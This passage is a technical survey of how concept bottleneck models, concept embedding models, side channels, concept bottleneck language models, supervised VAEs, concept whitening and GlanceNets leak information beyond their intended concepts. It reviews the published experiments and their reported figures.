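Many recent CBMs avoid human annotation by using a language model to propose concepts and a vision-language model to score them. The best-known vision-language model, CLIP, was trained on captioned images to turn both images and texts into vectors. The score for "red wings" is the similarity between the image's vector and the vector for those words. This score is the image's position along a direction set by the words, so, like a distance from a boundary, it carries information beyond whether the concept is present. It may also track the concept poorly, since *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that CLIP scores do not reliably separate images that contain a concept from images that lack it.

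*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared concepts written by the language model GPT-3 with random phrases of one to five English words. On the bird photographs, 512 random phrases worked as well as 512 GPT-3 concepts. With 256 phrases, accuracy was only slightly lower, but with 64 it dropped sharply.

The head can recover the image's original features if there are as many scores as features, provided that no phrase's direction is a combination of the others. For example, suppose the image vector has two features, a and b, and two arbitrary phrases give the scores s₁ = 2a + b and s₂ = a − b. Then a = (s₁ + s₂)/3 and b = (s₁ − 2s₂)/3. The head can build these sums into its weights and work with the original features, whatever the phrases mean.

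Yan and colleagues suggest that random phrases work well because their vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each score adds new information. They also tried phrases whose vectors point in similar directions, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings". A large set of these similar phrases lost information that random phrases preserved. Small sets of similar phrases did better than random ones, presumably because they describe birds.

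Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved how quickly the loss of information shrinks. Suppose a network supplies d features, and k concept directions are drawn at random and never trained. Take any linear classifier that uses the features directly, with weights w. The best linear head on the k random scores can imitate its output with an expected squared error of at most

v · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖²

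where v is the largest variance of the features in any direction. This bound falls in a straight line as k grows and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features.

Real networks may need fewer random directions. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which the developer adds a small concept layer and a head to a finished network without changing it. The network's features often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are features. If the surface is flat and has m dimensions, m random directions are enough to recover the features exactly, and the paper gives a formula for a head that does this. For curved surfaces, the required number grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of the number of features. In experiments on four image datasets, post-hoc concept bottleneck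 models with real concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random directions.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) attributes the leakage to the use of two linear layers in a row. If the concept layer multiplies the features by one matrix and the head multiplies the result by another, the two matrices combine into one, and the model can behave like a linear classifier without concepts. This requires enough concepts, since a handful would still restrict the head, which is consistent with the drop at 64 random phrases. Such a model reached over 85% accuracy on a set of 100 kinds of object, both when its concepts were random strings of letters and when they were terms from Roman law.

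One proposed remedy is to put a non-linear step inside the concept encoder. With this step, the model reached 85.5% accuracy with suitable concepts and about 25 points less with random words. The choice of concepts therefore mattered, but the model still reached roughly 60% with random words, where guessing would give 1%. The encoders in the digit experiments were also non-linear, and they leaked.

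### Limiting how many concepts the head may use

Because random directions work only in large numbers, Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing CBMs only when their heads use equally few concepts. A linear head has one weight for each pair of class and concept, and the number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per class. A penalty during training sets most weights to zero, and the developer adjusts the penalty until the NEC is, say, 5. People can then check every concept behind a prediction.

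The limit worked as intended with features from CLIP. At an NEC of 5, an untrained random concept layer identified 25.4% of the birds, compared with 60.4% for the VLG-CBM, the model that the paper introduces. The limit worked much less well with features from a network that had already learned to recognise these species. With those features, the random layer identified 68.9%, which was less than the VLG-CBM's 75.8% but well above the 53.5% of an earlier design that learns its concept scores from CLIP. These features already separate the species, so a few random directions can probably pick out each one. The limit also applies to each class separately, so the 200 species can together use all 512 random directions.

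The VLG-CBM also leaks through its concept labels. A language model lists visual features for each class, and an object detector searches for them only in images of that class. A concept listed for only one class can therefore be labelled "present" only in images of that class. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out that learning such a concept is nearly the same as learning the class. When they replaced the concepts with random words, the model almost matched an unrestricted network while using only one or two concepts per prediction. When they had the detector check every concept on every image, accuracy dropped substantially for both real concepts and random words.

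De Santis and colleagues also changed the measure. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model, even if the members of a class look very different from one another. Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), is calculated for each prediction. They multiply each concept's score by its weight and count how many concepts are needed to reach, for example, 95% of the total, ignoring signs.

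They then built a CBM from concepts extracted from the network's own features. At an NCC of 5, it identified 73.7% of the birds, compared with 69.1% for the VLG-CBM with the corrected labels. At an NCC of 10 or more, it did about as well as with random words. They conclude that the limit is not enough to eliminate leakage, because random words still do much better than chance. The limit restricts how many units the head uses but not what each unit holds, and the one-unit knee models show how much a single unit can hold.

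### What accuracy shows about the concepts

A unit can predict an outcome well even if the concept it is meant to represent does not. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* gives the example of a unit for "increased tremors" that is a good predictor of Parkinson's disease. This doesn't show that tremors and the disease are strongly correlated in the data, since the unit may carry other information from the patient's movement recordings. A developer who wants to show that the concepts matter needs to compare the model with at least two others, one that uses the same number of random concepts and one that uses a concept oracle.

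Where the correct rule for the task is known, one can also put that rule in place of the learned head. Schmalwasser and colleagues did this with artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square. The shape, colour and texture together determine which of 36 classes the object belongs to. The table compares the two heads for several ways of training the concept layer:

| Source of the concept labels | Learned head | Correct rule |
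|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, a quarter of them flipped at random | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, very different images | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| Object detector | 100% | 4% |

The learned head was almost perfect every time, even when the units were useless as estimates of their concepts. Random labelling errors did little harm because they tend to cancel out in training, unlike errors that follow a pattern in the images. The 4% is an extreme case because the detector had learned from natural photographs and often failed to find simple shapes on a white background.

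Units can estimate their concept badly without leaking, and the reverse is also possible. In the first row, the units made no concept errors, but a leakage score showed that the learned head still used surplus information. The learned head's accuracy revealed neither problem in any of the five rows.

The bird photographs, on which most CBMs are compared, have no such rule, but people annotated each image. Koh and colleagues replaced these annotations with a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 concept labels, even for parts of the bird that are out of view. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that these species-level concept labels agree with the annotations of individual images only about 82% of the time. Koh and colleagues' CBMs predicted the species-level labels with 97%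 accuracy, so they must have got part of that accuracy by recognising the species. Each species also has its own combination of labels, so even perfectly hard units can identify it.

When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the human annotations of each image, the best one identified the species only 37.5% of the time, while widely used CBMs exceed 70%. The 37.5% figure is a rough reference point, not a strict maximum, because the annotations come from one crowd worker per image and contain mistakes, and a network may detect gradations that a yes-or-no label misses.

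A further experiment suggests that much of the difference arises because each concept score can draw on a large area of the photograph. When the researchers restricted the network to computing each score from a small patch, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the annotations support.

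## What happens when each concept gets a vector, or the model gets free units?

When a concept set is incomplete, some designers represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, or add free units next to the concept units. Either change can raise accuracy, but also makes it harder to tell what information the head uses.

### Two vectors for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced the concept embedding model (CEM), which makes a prediction in five steps:

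1. A deep network turns the input into a short list of numbers, h.
2. For each concept, two small layers compute two vectors from h. The vector c⁺ stands for "present" and c⁻ for "absent".
3. A scoring function takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in both vectors and converts it to a probability p̂ that the concept is present.
4. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to that probability: ĉ = p̂ · c⁺ + (1 − p̂) · c⁻.
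5. A linear head receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts and predicts the task label.

Suppose c⁺ = (2, 1), c⁻ = (0, −1) and p̂ = 0.9. The mixed vector is then (1.8, 0.8). A user who knows that the concept is absent sets p̂ to 0, and the head receives (0, −1) instead. On the bird photographs each vector has 16 numbers, so the head receives 112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers.

The model is trained jointly, with random interventions. For each concept, with probability 0.25, the true value replaces p̂ in the mixture, so the head receives only c⁺ or only c⁻. This prepares the model for user corrections.

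### Why the vectors can carry anything

The concept loss depends only on the probability p̂, which depends on the vectors only through one weighted sum. If the scoring function gives both numbers in c⁺ a weight of 1, then (2, 1) and (12, −9) produce the same probability and therefore the same concept loss. With 16 numbers in each of the two vectors, the sum combines 32 numbers, which can vary in 31 independent directions without changing the sum.

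In a model with one number per concept, surplus raises the concept loss at least a little. In a CEM, it can lie in directions that don't affect the concept loss, however large λ is. The vector for one concept also has enough room in the bird model to hold everything the network extracted from the photograph, because h has only 16 numbers.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues wanted this extra capacity. They argue that it is safer than free units because the concept labels supervise the whole vector, but the labels constrain only the weighted sum.

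A test on one of their artificial datasets shows that CEMs use the extra capacity to carry information beyond the concepts. Each example contains two random arrows in a plane, and the task is to decide whether the angle between them is less than 90°. The two concepts record which side of a fixed line each arrow points to. The angle is below 90° for three-quarters of the pairs on the same side and one-quarter of the pairs on opposite sides, so the true concepts allow an accuracy of at most 75%. The CEM reached 97%, about the same as a network without concepts.

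On the bird photographs, the CEM identified species with 77.1% accuracy when it had all 112 concepts and 76.8% when it had only 28. Parisini and colleagues point out that removing up to 90% of the bird concepts barely changes a CEM's task accuracy. The concept labels are partly redundant, so a smaller set might have been enough, but CBMs with hard or soft units did lose accuracy when the researchers removed concepts in the same way.

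Using the 28-concept model's mixed vectors, simple linear classifiers also predicted the 84 concepts whose labels were missing, with an average accuracy of 94.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present this as a sign that the vectors are interpretable, but it also shows that the vectors carry information about concepts they weren't assigned to represent. When concept labels are set by species, vectors that reveal the species can reveal all the concepts.

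The paper's other evidence of interpretability is a score that groups examples with similar vectors and checks whether the examples in each group have the same label for the concept. The score measures whether a vector carries enough information about its concept, but not whether it also carries other information. On the bird dataset, the CEM scored 86%, a CBM with soft units 81% and a network trained without concepts 82%.

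### Surplus moves from the probabilities to the vectors

Parisini and colleagues trained CEMs with different values of λ and different rates of random intervention, then estimated the information in the vectors. They could not use their usual leakage scores, which subtract the information in the true concept from the information in the unit. Estimates of mutual information are biased by an amount that depends on the number of dimensions, so an estimate for a vector is not comparable with one for a yes-or-no label. Instead, they compared models by the share of the uncertainty about the task label that each mixed vector removes. This comparison shows which vectors carry more task information, but not exactly how much of that information is leakage.

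Models whose vectors carried more task information had higher task accuracy, while concept accuracy was unrelated to either. In plots, the vectors for a single concept clustered by task label, and some also clustered by the values of other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the vectors for "has white wings", which split into two groups by wing colour and then into smaller groups by species. They described this as a meaningful hierarchy, though it is also how concept-task leakage appears in a vector.

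Stronger concept supervision reduced leakage in the probabilities, as it does in an ordinary CBM, but not in the vectors. As λ and the rate of random interventions rose, the vectors became better at predicting their own concepts, but also better at predicting the others. No combination of the two settings produced the first improvement without the second. Some of this is expected when concepts are related, since a vector that predicts "black wing" more accurately will also predict "black tail" better. Parisini and colleagues conclude that the surplus information moves from the probabilities into the vectors.

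A CEM shows its users the probabilities, but its head receives the vectors. A developer who checks only the probabilities for leakage could therefore raise λ, see the scores improve and wrongly conclude that the model now relies more strictly on its concepts.

### Alignment leakage

For any input, a concept's aligned vector, as Parisini and colleagues call it, is c⁺ if the concept is present and c⁻ if it is absent. A correct intervention always passes the aligned vector to the head. They found that training can make this vector more informative about the task than the concept's other vector, an effect they call alignment leakage.

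The mixing formula suggests how this happens. The task gradient for c⁺ is the mixed vector's gradient multiplied by p̂, and the task gradient for c⁻ is the same gradient multiplied by 1 − p̂. If the concept is present and p̂ is 0.9, the aligned vector, c⁺, receives a training signal from the task nine times as strong as the one c⁻ receives. During a random intervention, c⁺ receives the entire signal. Accurate concept predictions and frequent interventions should therefore both strengthen the effect, and Parisini and colleagues found more alignment leakage at high values of λ and high intervention rates.

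To measure alignment leakage, they estimated how much information about the task each vector contains when it is aligned, and subtracted the amount it contains when it is not. The difference was clearly above zero on the bird photographs and on TabularToy, a small artificial dataset based on the three-coordinate one. The effect did not appear on dSprites (images of simple shapes), 3dshapes (the computer-generated rooms) or HAM10K (images of skin lesions, which the model classifies as benign or malignant).

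Leakage makes interventions harder to interpret. Correcting a concept can improve the task prediction because the correction selects a more informative vector, even if the head makes little use of the concept itself.

Later designs are meant to make the vectors more uniform. *V-CEM* (2025) reports vectors that cluster more tightly by concept than a CEM's, with similar task accuracy. Tighter clusters should leave less room for information beyond the concept, although small differences within a cluster can still carry some.

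### Free units and bypassed concepts

Free units can carry the missing information, so the concept units do not have to. In the three-coordinate experiment, adding one free unit seemed to remove most of the extra leakage caused by the missing concept. Researchers often call a group of free units a residual or a side channel.

However, the usual loss does not restrict the free units to information missing from the concepts, so the head can often take the same information from either the concept units or the free units.

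For example, suppose the task score should equal the value of one concept, and n free units each hold a copy of that value. The score is right whenever the weights on the concept unit and the free units add up to 1. If the developer penalises the sum of the squared weights, the penalty is smallest when every unit has the same weight, 1/(n + 1). With 15 free units, the concept unit has a weight of 1/16, so a user who corrects it from 0 to 1 changes the score by about 0.06 instead of 1. The concept unit may be perfectly accurate and contain no surplus, yet the score depends mostly on the free units.

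Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that correcting the concepts in a bird model with 112 concept units and 1,680 free units had little effect on its task accuracy, even though it predicted the concepts about as accurately as their other models. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model that relies too heavily on free units is equivalent to a network without concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga treats a side channel as part of every concept's representation, so it can contain both concept-task and inter-concept leakage. He still defends the extra capacity when the concept set is incomplete.

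### Separating the side channel from the concepts

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, compared three ways to keep concept information out of the free units:

- **Whitening** transforms the concept and free units together so that they are no longer correlated with one another.
- **A correlation penalty** adds the squared covariances between concept units and free units to the loss.
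- **A mutual information penalty** uses a second network that predicts the free units from the concepts. The penalty is large if its predictions fit an example's own concepts much better than the concepts of other examples.

Whitening and the correlation penalty remove only linear relationships. Suppose a free unit is 0 when a concept is absent, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when it is present. The unit's covariance with the concept is zero, but its value still shows whether the concept is present. The mutual information penalty can detect this dependence.

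To study the side channel on its own, the researchers trained the head on true concept values and let the task gradients reach only the free units. They then tested each model with the true concepts, with concepts from a randomly chosen other image, and with random values in the free units. These are the accuracies on the bird photographs:

| Side channel | Predicted concepts | True concepts | Random concepts | Random free units |
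|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| No separation | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Correlation penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

Without separation, the model still identified 75% of the birds when it received another photograph's concepts, so it was mostly ignoring them. Yet giving it the true concepts raised its accuracy from 79% to 93%. Zabounidis and colleagues note that testing a model only with correct concepts can make it seem to rely on them much more than it does.

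The mutual information penalty worked best, but it did not completely separate the free units from the concepts. With random concepts, the model was 19% accurate, compared with 2% for the model without a side channel, so the free units still carried information that the concepts already supplied. On the knee X-rays, the penalty separated them almost completely. Random concepts reduced accuracy from 67% to 40%, about the same as without a side channel, while random free units reduced it only to 66%.

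The concepts in these two cases were complete, so the side channel was not needed. Side channels are meant for incomplete concepts, which the researchers tested with a third dataset, CIFAR-100. It has 100 kinds of object in 20 groups of five, and they used the groups as concepts. Knowing the true group narrows the answer to five options, so a random guess among them would be right 20% of the time. An ideal free unit would record only which of the five is right, without also encoding the group.

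The model with the mutual information penalty scored 60% with predicted groups, as high as without separation. With true groups it scored 83%, compared with 72% without separation, and with random groups it fell to 8%. Ideal separation would have given about 4% with random groups, because a random group is right one time in 20 and the model picks the right object about 83% of the time when the group is right. The other three models, including those with whitening or a correlation penalty, scored 59% with random groups. This suggests that most of the overlap was non-linear, or that the weaker methods did not remove even the linear part.

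Separation does not help much if the concepts are of little use. The researchers also trained bird models on the annotations of individual photographs instead of the species-level labels. Without a side channel, accuracy with the true annotations was only 37%, close to the 37.5% that Saralajew and colleagues found. A side channel raised ordinary accuracy to 76%, and accuracy with random concepts was still 74%. The mutual information penalty lowered these figures to 73% and 54%. The head still relied mainly on the free units because they were the better source of information.

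### Free units in language models

No practical list of concepts determines which word comes next in a text, so concept bottleneck language models need free units, and the risk that predictions will bypass the concepts is high.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adds a layer of concept units and a parallel layer of free units to Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. A linear classifier is trained to predict the concepts from the free units, while the free units are trained to make the classifier give every concept the same probability. Developers call this adversarial training because the two parts are trained toward opposite objectives.

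To test the result, the researchers set one concept unit to a high value and the others to 0, had the model generate text without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text matched the concept. If the concept units had no influence, the success rate would be one divided by the number of concepts.

| Texts | Number of concepts | No influence | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
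|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 2 | 50% | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 50% | 69% | 95% |
| News (AGnews) | 4 | 25% | 52% | 85% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 14 | 7% | 21% | 76% |

With ordinary training, the success rate was near chance on the film reviews but two to three times chance on the news and encyclopedia texts, though Sun and colleagues describe the results as close to random. The concept units had some influence, and adversarial training greatly increased it. Both versions recognised concepts in existing text equally well, so concept accuracy again did not reveal the difference in influence. The main drawback of adversarial training was on the film reviews, where the generated text became much less predictable to another language model, a sign of lower fluency.

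High success rates show that the concept units influence the text, but they don't rule out concept information in the free units. The adversary was linear, so it could miss information encoded nonlinearly. A stricter test would train a new, more flexible classifier on the free units after the model has been trained.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied the idea on a much larger scale. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and draws on a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. Just before predicting words, it splits its internal vector h into three parts:

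h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, û is a similar sum for a larger number of unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. The three parts always add up to h, so the split alone does not restrict what reaches the head. Any restriction has to come from training, which randomly drops parts of ε to reduce the model's reliance on it.

Two further measures address leakage. Training at first always replaces the predicted values of the named concepts with their labels, then does so less often, which limits how much the word-prediction loss can distort those predictions. A penalty on the covariance between k̂ and û discourages the unnamed concepts from repeating information in the named ones.

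The reported results do not show how much the model relies on its named concepts. Madsen and colleagues calculate that concepts account for 88% of the size of the contributions to a word's score, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so a model that barely used the named ones could also reach 88%.

The covariance penalty fell as the models grew, so the linear separation improved with scale. Steerling-8B's penalty of 1.55 was better than the 2.16 the researchers had extrapolated from computing power alone, but worse than the 0.62 extrapolated from model size and amount of training text. They argue that a linear measure is right because the head is linear. Zero covariance does make the two parts' contributions to each word's score uncorrelated, but the parts can still share information. Suppose an unnamed concept is 0 in most text and either +1 or −1, equally often, in text about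 sport. The head can raise the score of "goal" at +1 and of "referee" at −1, so it can produce sports words without using the named concept "sport".

Research on models of gene activity in single cells has run into the same limit. *scCBGM* (2026) uses a covariance penalty to separate named concepts from unknown factors, but its proof covers only small, first-order changes. *When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the covariance penalty with one that compares every pair of cells in a batch and is large if cells with similar concept values also tend to have similar values in their free units. This penalty also detects non-linear dependence. In the sport example, texts with the same value of the unnamed concept would either all be about sport or all not be, so the penalty would detect the overlap that covariance misses.

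## Do supervised latent dimensions leak too?

A latent dimension (a coordinate of a latent variable model) that a developer assigns to a labelled factor can leak for the same reasons as a unit in a CBM. It can also leak because these models learn to rebuild the input from their latent dimensions, and almost every detail of the input helps with that, whether or not the detail matters to any task.

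### Labels in a variational autoencoder

The usual model of this kind is the variational autoencoder (VAE). For each input, its encoder computes a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every latent dimension. The model draws a random value from the bell curve that these two numbers describe, and a decoder reconstructs the input from the drawn values. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty. For one dimension and one input, the penalty is

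½ · (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1. If that holds for every input, the dimension contains only noise. For the dimension to carry information, its mean has to vary between inputs, and a smaller s lets the decoder distinguish means that are closer together. Varying the mean and reducing s both raise the penalty, so a VAE tends to store a detail only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the increase.

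This loss does not determine which factor each dimension stores. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (Shi, 2026) trained VAEs on dSprites without labels and added a term that rewards each dimension for taking varied values. Factors with few possible values, such as shape and size, tended to end up in the same dimension. With three shapes and six sizes, a dimension that stores both has to represent 18 combinations.

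Labels can determine which factor each latent dimension represents. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) rescaled each factor to lie between 0 and 1 and added a label loss, the cross-entropy between the rescaled value and the sigmoid of the corresponding dimension's mean. The weight on this loss has the same role as λ in a CBM.

The decoder still receives the labelled dimensions along with the others, so training also adjusts them to improve the reconstruction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dimension for "smiling" has s = 1 and that its mean is slightly higher for faces lit from the left. The noise hides this difference from the decoder. Lowering s to 0.1 would reveal it, but would raise the penalty by 1.8. The reconstruction error is summed over all pixels, and even a small image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096, so an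 average improvement of 0.0005 per pixel would outweigh the higher penalty. The label loss depends only on the mean, so it would not change. The encoder could store the lighting in a free dimension for about the same penalty, but the loss does not favour that.

Stronger label supervision reduced mixing in experiments by Locatello and colleagues. They trained thousands of models on four image datasets, with labels for only 100 or 1,000 images, and estimated the mutual information between each factor and each dimension. As they increased the weight on the label loss, the dimensions carried less information about factors assigned to other dimensions. The factors in these datasets vary independently, so this is a reduction in inter-concept leakage.

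However, these models had labels for every factor, so each factor had its own dimension. The result is weak evidence about unlabelled factors, such as the lighting. When Locatello and colleagues labelled only two factors in 100 images, adding the label loss to training worked no better than training VAEs without labels and then using the labels to choose among them.

### Guided-VAE cleans the rest of the code

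Ding, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Variational Autoencoder for Disentanglement Learning*, went further and trained the other dimensions not to predict a labelled factor. In one experiment, they used photographs of celebrities and assigned one of 16 dimensions to gender and another to smiling. Their Guided-VAE has two classifiers for each labelled factor:

- The excitation classifier predicts the factor from its own dimension, and the encoder learns to help it succeed.
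- The inhibition classifier predicts the factor from all the remaining dimensions, and the encoder learns to make it fail.

Inhibition removes information about smiling from the other dimensions, but it removes nothing from the dimension assigned to smiling. If that dimension also contains information about the lighting, that information can stay there, because the excitation classifier can ignore it and the inhibition classifier never receives it.

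With several labelled factors, the method also reduces the information each labelled dimension carries about the other labelled factors. For example, the gender dimension is one of the "remaining" dimensions for smiling, so training discourages it from predicting smiling. Information about unlabelled factors can stay. Predicting one factor also conflicts with not predicting another when the two are related. If women smile more often in the photographs, a dimension that predicts gender perfectly must also help to predict smiling.

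When Ding and colleagues left out inhibition, moving along the gender dimension also changed smiles and sunglasses in the generated faces. Adding inhibition back reduced these unwanted changes. Their evidence is a set of sample pictures, which show how the decoder responds to a dimension but do not measure all the information the encoder puts in it.

Ding and colleagues measured this leakage in a version of their model trained on handwritten digits without labels. A second decoder could use half of the dimensions only to shift, rotate, stretch or slant the image, so these dimensions should reveal little about which digit it shows. A linear classifier still identified the digit from them 73% of the time when there were eight and 58% when there were 16, compared with 10% for guessing. Using the other half, it was right over 96% of the time, which Ding and colleagues take as a sign of successful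 separation. Some of the information in the first half may be legitimate, since people slant some digits more than others, but 73% is high for slant and size alone.

Later descriptions sometimes overstate what the method does. Stewart, Danielescu and colleagues (2022), in *Encoding Event-Based Data With a Hybrid SNN Guided Variational Auto-encoder*, applied it to recordings of hand gestures and wrote that the guided dimensions learn to encode only information relevant to their labels. However, the loss has no term that keeps other information out of those dimensions.

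The difference could matter in medicine. In *Disentangling Hippocampal Shape Variations*, Rabbi, Kiechle and colleagues (2024) trained a VAE on 3D models of the hippocampus, a brain region, with one dimension for multiple sclerosis and one for age. They replaced the classifiers with losses based on distances between examples and obtained higher disentanglement scores than Guided-VAE. They then generated shapes to study how the hippocampus changes with age in people with the disease. If the disease dimension also encoded an unlabelled factor, such as head size, varying that dimension would change both.

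### Concept whitening

Another approach, which *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduces, changes the axes of a layer in an ordinary image classifier. It first whitens the layer's values by subtracting their average and multiplying them by a matrix, so that every axis has a variance of 1 and no two axes are correlated. It then rotates the axes so that examples of each concept have the highest possible average value on that concept's axis. The axes stay uncorrelated after the rotation. The rest of the network receives the values on all the axes, and those without a concept act as free units.

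Removing correlation leaves non-linear relationships in place, as it did with free units, and a rotation can create new ones. Suppose two independent axes each take the value 1 or −1 with equal probability. Rotating them by 45 degrees moves the four possible points to (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). Each axis still has a variance of 1, and their correlation is zero. But a value of 1.41 on the first axis now means the second is 0, and on average each axis provides 1 bit of information about the other.

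The rotation step can even select the dependent arrangement. If every example of one concept lies at (1.41, 0) and every example of another lies at (0, 1.41), their average values are highest when the axes pass through those two points.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* describes a test of concept whitening on images of the digits 1 to 6, where the task was to decide whether a digit is less than 4. The whitened layer had eight axes. The researchers aligned one with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and gave "is a 3" no axis. They then trained a small new network to predict the concepts from a single axis, and it predicted each of the three with over 95% accuracy from any of the eight axes. With an uninformative axis, the network could reach only about 83%, by always answering "no", because each concept applies to about one image in six.

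Each axis in this network is a grid of values for different regions of the image rather than a single number, so it can show much of a digit's shape. The checks that Chen and colleagues proposed reduce each grid to one summary value, and the model passed them. Its axes were less correlated than before, and the summary values ranked both aligned concepts with an AUC above 0.9. Most training runs achieved a high AUC for only one of the two concepts, so the researchers chose a run that did well on both.

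The new network used the whole grid, but the classifier in this experiment averaged each grid before its final step, so it could use only part of the information that the new network found. If a developer whitened an earlier layer instead, the later layers would receive the full grids.

### Alignment and the split code of GlanceNets

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, began by defining what a labelled dimension should be. A dimension is aligned with a factor if it meets two conditions:

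- **Disentanglement:** fixing the factor also fixes the dimension, whatever values the other factors take.
- **Monotonicity:** as the factor increases, the dimension always moves in the same direction.

For example, a dimension equal to twice an object's size is aligned with size. A dimension equal to the size plus a tenth of the rotation angle fails the first condition. One that gives small, medium and large objects the values 1, 3 and 2 fails the second, although it does not leak. A dimension that meets the first condition exactly cannot carry surplus information, so perfect alignment would rule out leakage.

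To score alignment, Marconato and colleagues fit a linear regression that predicts the factors from the dimensions, then measure how each dimension's weights are spread across the factors. With two factors, a dimension with all its weight on one scores 1, and a dimension with 90% on one and 10% on the other scores 0.53. The score for the whole code is a weighted average over its dimensions. Because the regression is linear and covers only labelled factors, a high score does not rule out other kinds of leakage.

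A GlanceNet is a VAE whose latent code has two parts. The labelled dimensions feed both the task head and the decoder, while the opaque dimensions feed only the decoder. The opaque dimensions can therefore store details needed for reconstruction without exposing them to the head. This is an advantage over ordinary free units, which let the head bypass the concepts.

But nothing forces the details into the opaque part, and two terms in the loss can push task information into the labelled part. One is the task loss, as in any jointly trained CBM. The other is the VAE penalty, which in a GlanceNet groups the codes by task label, because it pulls each code towards a typical point for its class instead of towards zero.

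Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with CBMs on three image datasets, with concept labels for 1% to 100% of the training images. GlanceNets had better alignment in 13 of 15 comparisons and similar task accuracy in 14.

In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) object that GlanceNets assume independent concepts and don't guarantee that the learned concepts are correct. Their method takes a representation from another model and matches its dimensions to concepts. For the linear version, they prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled examples.

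The proof guarantees the matching but not the absence of leakage, because it assumes that each dimension already depends on a single underlying variable. In the simplest case, it also requires the correlation between any two dimensions to be below 1/14, or about 0.07. This is close to independence, which Fokkema and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming.

### Are GlanceNets leak-proof?

Marconato and colleagues describe GlanceNets as leak-proof. The claim depends on treating leakage as a mismatch between training and test data. Factors that stay fixed during training vary at test time, and the dimensions respond to them in ways that training did not control. On this view, a model can prevent leakage by recognising unfamiliar inputs and refusing to classify them.

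A GlanceNet rejects an input if its reconstruction error is unusually large or if its code is too far from the typical point of every class. Each threshold keeps 95% of the training examples, so together they reject at most 10%.

Marconato and colleagues tested this in two ways. The first was a version of the earlier experiment on even digits. According to the original paper, that experiment's training data had no 4s or 5s, but Marconato's team trained the encoder only on 4s and 5s, with one dimension for each. They then encoded the other eight digits and trained a linear classifier to tell from these two dimensions whether a digit was even.

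The second test used dSprites. The encoder learned shape, size and rotation from images in which the shape was always near the centre. A linear classifier then had to use the resulting code to tell whether a shape was near the bottom left or the top right corner.

They measured leakage as twice the distance between the classifier's accuracy and one half:

leakage = 2 · |accuracy − ½|

Guessing gives 0% and perfect classification gives 100%. The accuracies in the table follow from the published leakage values, which are approximate.

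| Model | Digits: leakage | Digits: accuracy | dSprites: leakage | dSprites: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 28% | 64% | 80% | 90% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | 30% | 65% | 98% | 99% |
| GlanceNet with rejection | 2% | 51% | near 0% | near 50% |

On this scale, the 69% accuracy in the original digit experiment would be 38% leakage. The two digit experiments used different training data and different classifiers, so the difference between 28% and 38% has no clear meaning.

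Without rejection, the GlanceNet leaked slightly more than the CBM on digits and considerably more on dSprites. In the digit test, it had eight opaque dimensions for storing other details, yet its two labelled dimensions still leaked. A supervised VAE with the ordinary penalty leaked about as much. Marconato and colleagues conclude that alignment and disentanglement are not enough to prevent leakage and that rejection is essential.

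The low figures in the last row, however, come mainly from how the test handles rejected images. The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the digits, and the researchers gave each rejected image a random label. If the other 15% leaked as much as before, the measured leakage would be 0.15 × 30% = 4.5%. Random labels therefore explain almost all of the fall from 30% to 2%, and the same rejection rate would reduce the CBM's 28% to about 4%. On dSprites, the model rejected almost every test image. The rejection rule doesn't change the dimensions, so anyone who reads them directly can still recover the surplus information.

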